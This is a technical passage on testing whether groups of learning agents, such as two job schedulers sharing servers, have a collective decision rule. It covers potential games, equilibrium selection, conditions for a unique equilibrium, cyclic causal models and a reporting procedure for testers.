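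Dadgostari and Nazemi use a classical test for potential games when actions vary smoothly. In the two-player case, a potential exists if a small increase in either player's action changes the other player's marginal payoff by the same amount. A similar test that weights the players' payoffs differently identifies a somewhat wider class of games.

The schedulers play a potential game with throughput as the potential Φ, but the pair may not maximise throughput. Φ has two peaks, one at "both on A" and one at "both on B", and a scheduler acting alone can only raise Φ from the pair's current position. When a = 0.5, the peak at A is half as high as the one at B, but a pair can still get stuck at A.

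If the pair starts split with a = 2, the result depends on the order of moves. Both end up on A if the scheduler on B moves first, and on B if the scheduler on A moves first. If they move at the same time, they swap servers and stay split.

Even the highest peak of Φ may not be the outcome the players prefer. In the stag hunt with a joint reward of 4, suppose Φ is 0 when both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3, so Φ falls to −3. If the other hunter then switches too, that hunter's payoff rises from 3 to 4, so Φ rises to −2. The highest peak is therefore "both hare", although both hunters would prefer "both stag". With two players and two actions each, the highest peak of the potential is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

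If a game has finitely many actions and a potential function, players who improve their payoffs one at a time will eventually stop changing their actions. A tester can then expect the group to settle, but still needs to find out which equilibrium it reaches.

### An order of preference over equilibria

A group could have a fixed order over joint policies, like the one that breaks ties for a single agent, and always play the equilibrium that comes first in that order. This would give the group a collective decision rule.

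The rule might be strange. With "both on A" at the top of the list, the schedulers use A for every positive a and switch to B only when a falls below zero. With "both on B" at the top, they use B for every value of a. The controller switches at a = 1, but neither list makes the pair do so, because the order doesn't depend on the equilibria's payoffs. A payoff-based convention such as "play whichever equilibrium gives both of us a higher payoff" would reproduce the controller's choices.

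Even an arbitrary fixed order for choosing among equilibria would help a tester, because the group would then change its policy only if the intervention changed which joint policies were equilibria. Without such a rule, a group can switch policies for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and the tester may mistake the switch for adaptation.

The size of this problem is easy to work out for the large population that starts each training run from a random share on A. With a = 2, two thirds of runs end on A and the rest on B, so two independent runs in the same environment end differently with probability

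2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

A run at a = 2 and a run at a = 0.5 end with different policies with probability 5/9. So a tester who only records whether the policy changed will record a change 44% of the time when the server hasn't changed and 56% of the time when it has slowed down. Telling these rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 300 comparisons of each kind.

Recording where each run ends is much more efficient. The share ending on A falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and about 30 runs in each environment are enough to detect that change. The tester can then report a definite response by the training process, expressed as a probability for each joint policy. This is weaker than a collective decision rule because it doesn't determine what any particular group will do.

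### What to say when there are several solutions

Researchers disagree about how causal models should treat such cases. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) does not need a unique solution because it requires the modeller to state which variables can respond and which are set from outside.

For the schedulers, this gives two different systems. In the first, each scheduler responds to a fixed choice by the other, and copies it. This system makes sense even for matching pennies without randomisation, where the players have no joint solution. In the second, both schedulers respond together to the value of a, and their response is definite only if the model includes a way of choosing between equilibria, such as a convention of taking the one with the higher payoff. White and Chalak would regard the cycle in the schedulers' graph as a by-product of drawing the two separate responses from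 the first system in one picture.

White and Chalak find that a single learning machine also needs a selection principle. Suppose a model predicts Y as α + βX, and X is always 2 while Y averages 10. Fixing either weight leaves one best value for the other, but if both are free, any pair with α + 2β = 10 is equally good, including (10, 0) and (0, 5). White and Chalak choose β = 0 because it makes the prediction simplest to compute. If the average of Y rises to 12, a learner that follows this principle moves from (10, 0) to (12, 0). A learner without it could move to (0, 6), changing both weights when it needed to change only one.

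Conventions don't settle every game, as White and Chalak acknowledge. Their example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other opera. The two equilibria, going to boxing together and going to the opera together, seem equally compelling.

Hammond and colleagues reply that models of this kind in effect include only one joint policy and so leave out the multiple equilibria that game theorists want to study. They prefer to report the answer for every equilibrium, which can be enough to settle a question. They built a simplified model of an insurance market to examine a pricing proposal from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. One hypothesis was that renewing customers would pay less. In the model, they paid £244 before the change and either £250 or £288 after it, depending on the equilibrium, so the hypothesis fails in either case.

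Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* already provides a logic for making such statements precisely. It distinguishes what holds in all solutions from what holds in at least one. Its example has the same equations as the schedulers, X = Y and Y = X, where each variable is 0 or 1. X is 0 in one solution and 1 in the other, so "X is 0 or X is 1" holds in all solutions, but neither "X is 0" nor "X is 1" does.

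If the equations have no solution, every statement about all solutions is trivially true. A tester who reports that a group "moves to B in every equilibrium" must therefore show that an equilibrium exists. Bob's game has none. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* allows for such cases, while Kenton and colleagues assume they don't occur.

Halpern also suggests reading cyclic equations as shorthand for a process in which each variable depends on earlier values of the others. This helps explain why a unique solution may not be enough in practice. In another of his examples, X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1, and the only solution is (0, 0). But if both variables start at 1 and update at the same time, they cycle through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) back to (1, 1), and never reach the solution. If a group adjusted this way, it would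 have a unique equilibrium, but the tester would still see no settled response.

Dadgostari and Nazemi include the selection rule in their definition of a game, so an intervention can replace that rule, just as it can set a variable, alter a payoff or change who is playing. For the schedulers, lowering *a* changes the payoffs, while opening a message channel could replace the selection rule. A tester can make these changes separately and see which one affects the pair's behavior.

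Their results apply only if the selection rule stays the same when something else changes. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) has the same requirement. A rule can stay the same and still pick a different equilibrium, as "take the one that pays more" does when a falls below 1. The requirement fails if the intervention changes the rule itself, as the wording of the notice about server A might, so the tester has to check for this.

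A tester who runs the training can fix its starting points and the messages that agents exchange, treat all of this as part of the system, and measure one response. With only a description of the game, a tester can't do this and should instead report the set of possible responses.

### When there is only one joint response

A tester can avoid these difficulties by choosing environments in which the group has only one equilibrium. In the simplest of these, every member has an action that is best whatever the others do, as the schedulers do when a = −1. Several weaker conditions also guarantee a single equilibrium.

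Suppose each scheduler chooses how many jobs to send to A, from 0 to 10. If its partner sends y jobs to A, its best choice is c + by, or 0 if that is negative and 10 if that is more than 10. Here b measures how strongly each scheduler reacts to the other.

| b | c | Equilibrium number of jobs for each scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | any number from 0 to 10 |
| 2 | −3 | 0, 3 or 10 |

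With b = 0.5, each round of responses halves the distance between any two starting points. Mutual adjustment is therefore a contraction, so the pair has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. For c between 0 and 5, each scheduler sends 2c jobs at that equilibrium. This is a collective decision rule that the tester can write down and check.

With b = 1 and c = 0, the schedulers copy each other exactly, as in the original example. With b = 2 and c = −3, they overreact. Dadgostari and Nazemi note that linear equations can have a unique solution even when mutual adjustment moves away from it. Without the limits of 0 and 10, the only solution here would be 3, but the limits add two more. Since real servers have limits, a tester should include them before concluding that a solution is unique.

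In 1965, J. B. Rosen proved uniqueness under a different condition. Each player chooses from a bounded continuous range, and each extra unit of its own action adds no more to its payoff than the last one did. Write gᵢ(x) for player i's marginal payoff at the joint action x. If there are positive weights rᵢ such that

Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) < 0

for every two different joint actions x and y, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Roughly, a player's own action must affect its marginal payoff more strongly than the other players' actions do, once we combine the effects across players.

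If each scheduler's marginal payoff is its best number minus its actual number, Rosen's condition holds when b is between −1 and 1. It can also hold where contraction fails. Suppose the first scheduler reacts to the second with b = 3 and the second reacts to the first with b = −3, so the first moves in the same direction as the second, while the second moves in the opposite direction from the first. With equal weights, the two cross-effects cancel and the equilibrium is unique. But each round of adjustment overshoots the equilibrium, so the pair may never settle there.

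If a partner's probability of using A rises by a small amount, a scheduler that makes noisy logit choices raises its own probability by at most λ(1 + a)/4 times as much, where λ is the precision of its choices. By contraction, the pair's response is therefore unique whenever λ(1 + a) is below 4. At precision 1, this gives the pair a collective decision rule for every a from 0 up to but not including 3. Failing the condition doesn't prove that there are several equilibria, since at precision 5 and a = 0.5, λ(1 + a) is 7.5, but the earlier calculation found only one solution.

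A selection rule can also produce a unique answer, but that answer is only as good as the reason for thinking the group follows the rule. Dadgostari and Nazemi mention choosing the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Under this rule, each scheduler's probability of using A rises from about 0.45 to about 0.55 when A slows down. That would be a poor prediction for a pair with no reason to favor even spreading.

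### The choice of variables

Whether the tester finds one agent, two or none depends partly on what the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues accept this, as their thermometer example shows, and note that the level of detail may affect whether a tester discovers any agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which consists of a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a choice of which changes in behavior count as adaptation.

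Abel and colleagues argue that each of these leaves the observer a choice. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. Any behavior is consistent with a reward that is always zero, so behavior alone doesn't reveal a meaningful goal. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense but not in another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

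Whether the schedulers have a decision rule depends mostly on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose engineers retrain the large population from an even split whenever the server changes. The population then ends on A if a is above 1 and on B if a is below 1. A system that includes the engineers and their procedure has exactly the same decision rule as the single controller, but the trained schedulers alone have no such rule. Similarly, the thermostat passes the test only when its designers are included.

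*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection is fair if the tester can choose the frame after seeing the results. But once the tester has fixed the boundary, the variables and the interventions, whether the policy changes is a fact that others can check. Two testers with different frames may then reach different verdicts without contradicting each other.

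Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables rules out some frames for a group. Every variable and its mechanism should have clear procedures for measuring and setting them. A tester who treats "the pair's policy" as one variable therefore has to be able to set both schedulers' policies together. Also, no value of one variable should exclude a value of another. "The pair's policy" and "the first scheduler's policy" can't both appear in the same diagram, because "both on A" excludes "first scheduler on B".

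### Reporting a verdict

A tester can report on a group in six steps:

1. State the boundary and the variables. Say whether the system includes the training process, any message channel or coordinator, and the agents' notes.
2. List the environments tested, and say what each member knew about the change and when it could adapt.
3. Give the joint responses in each environment. Say whether they come from calculation or from training runs, and report any failure to settle.
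4. If there are several, say what selected among them, whether that lies inside the boundary, and whether the intervention could have altered it.
5. Check that each member can carry out its part with what it observes.
6. Give separate verdicts on each member, on whether the group adapted to each change, and on the range of environments for which it has a decision rule.

For a pair of best-responding schedulers that both know the value of a, the report might read as follows. The boundary contains only the two schedulers and the servers. Each scheduler is an agent, because it changes its choice when the tester fixes its partner at 50/50 and lowers a from 2 to 0.5. The pair adapts by moving from A to B when a falls from 2 to −1. It has a collective decision rule for negative values of a, which is to use B, but it has none for positive values unless the tester can identify what selects the equilibrium.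 If both schedulers follow a convention of choosing the equilibrium with the higher payoff, the rule extends to every value of a except 1, where the two servers are equally good.
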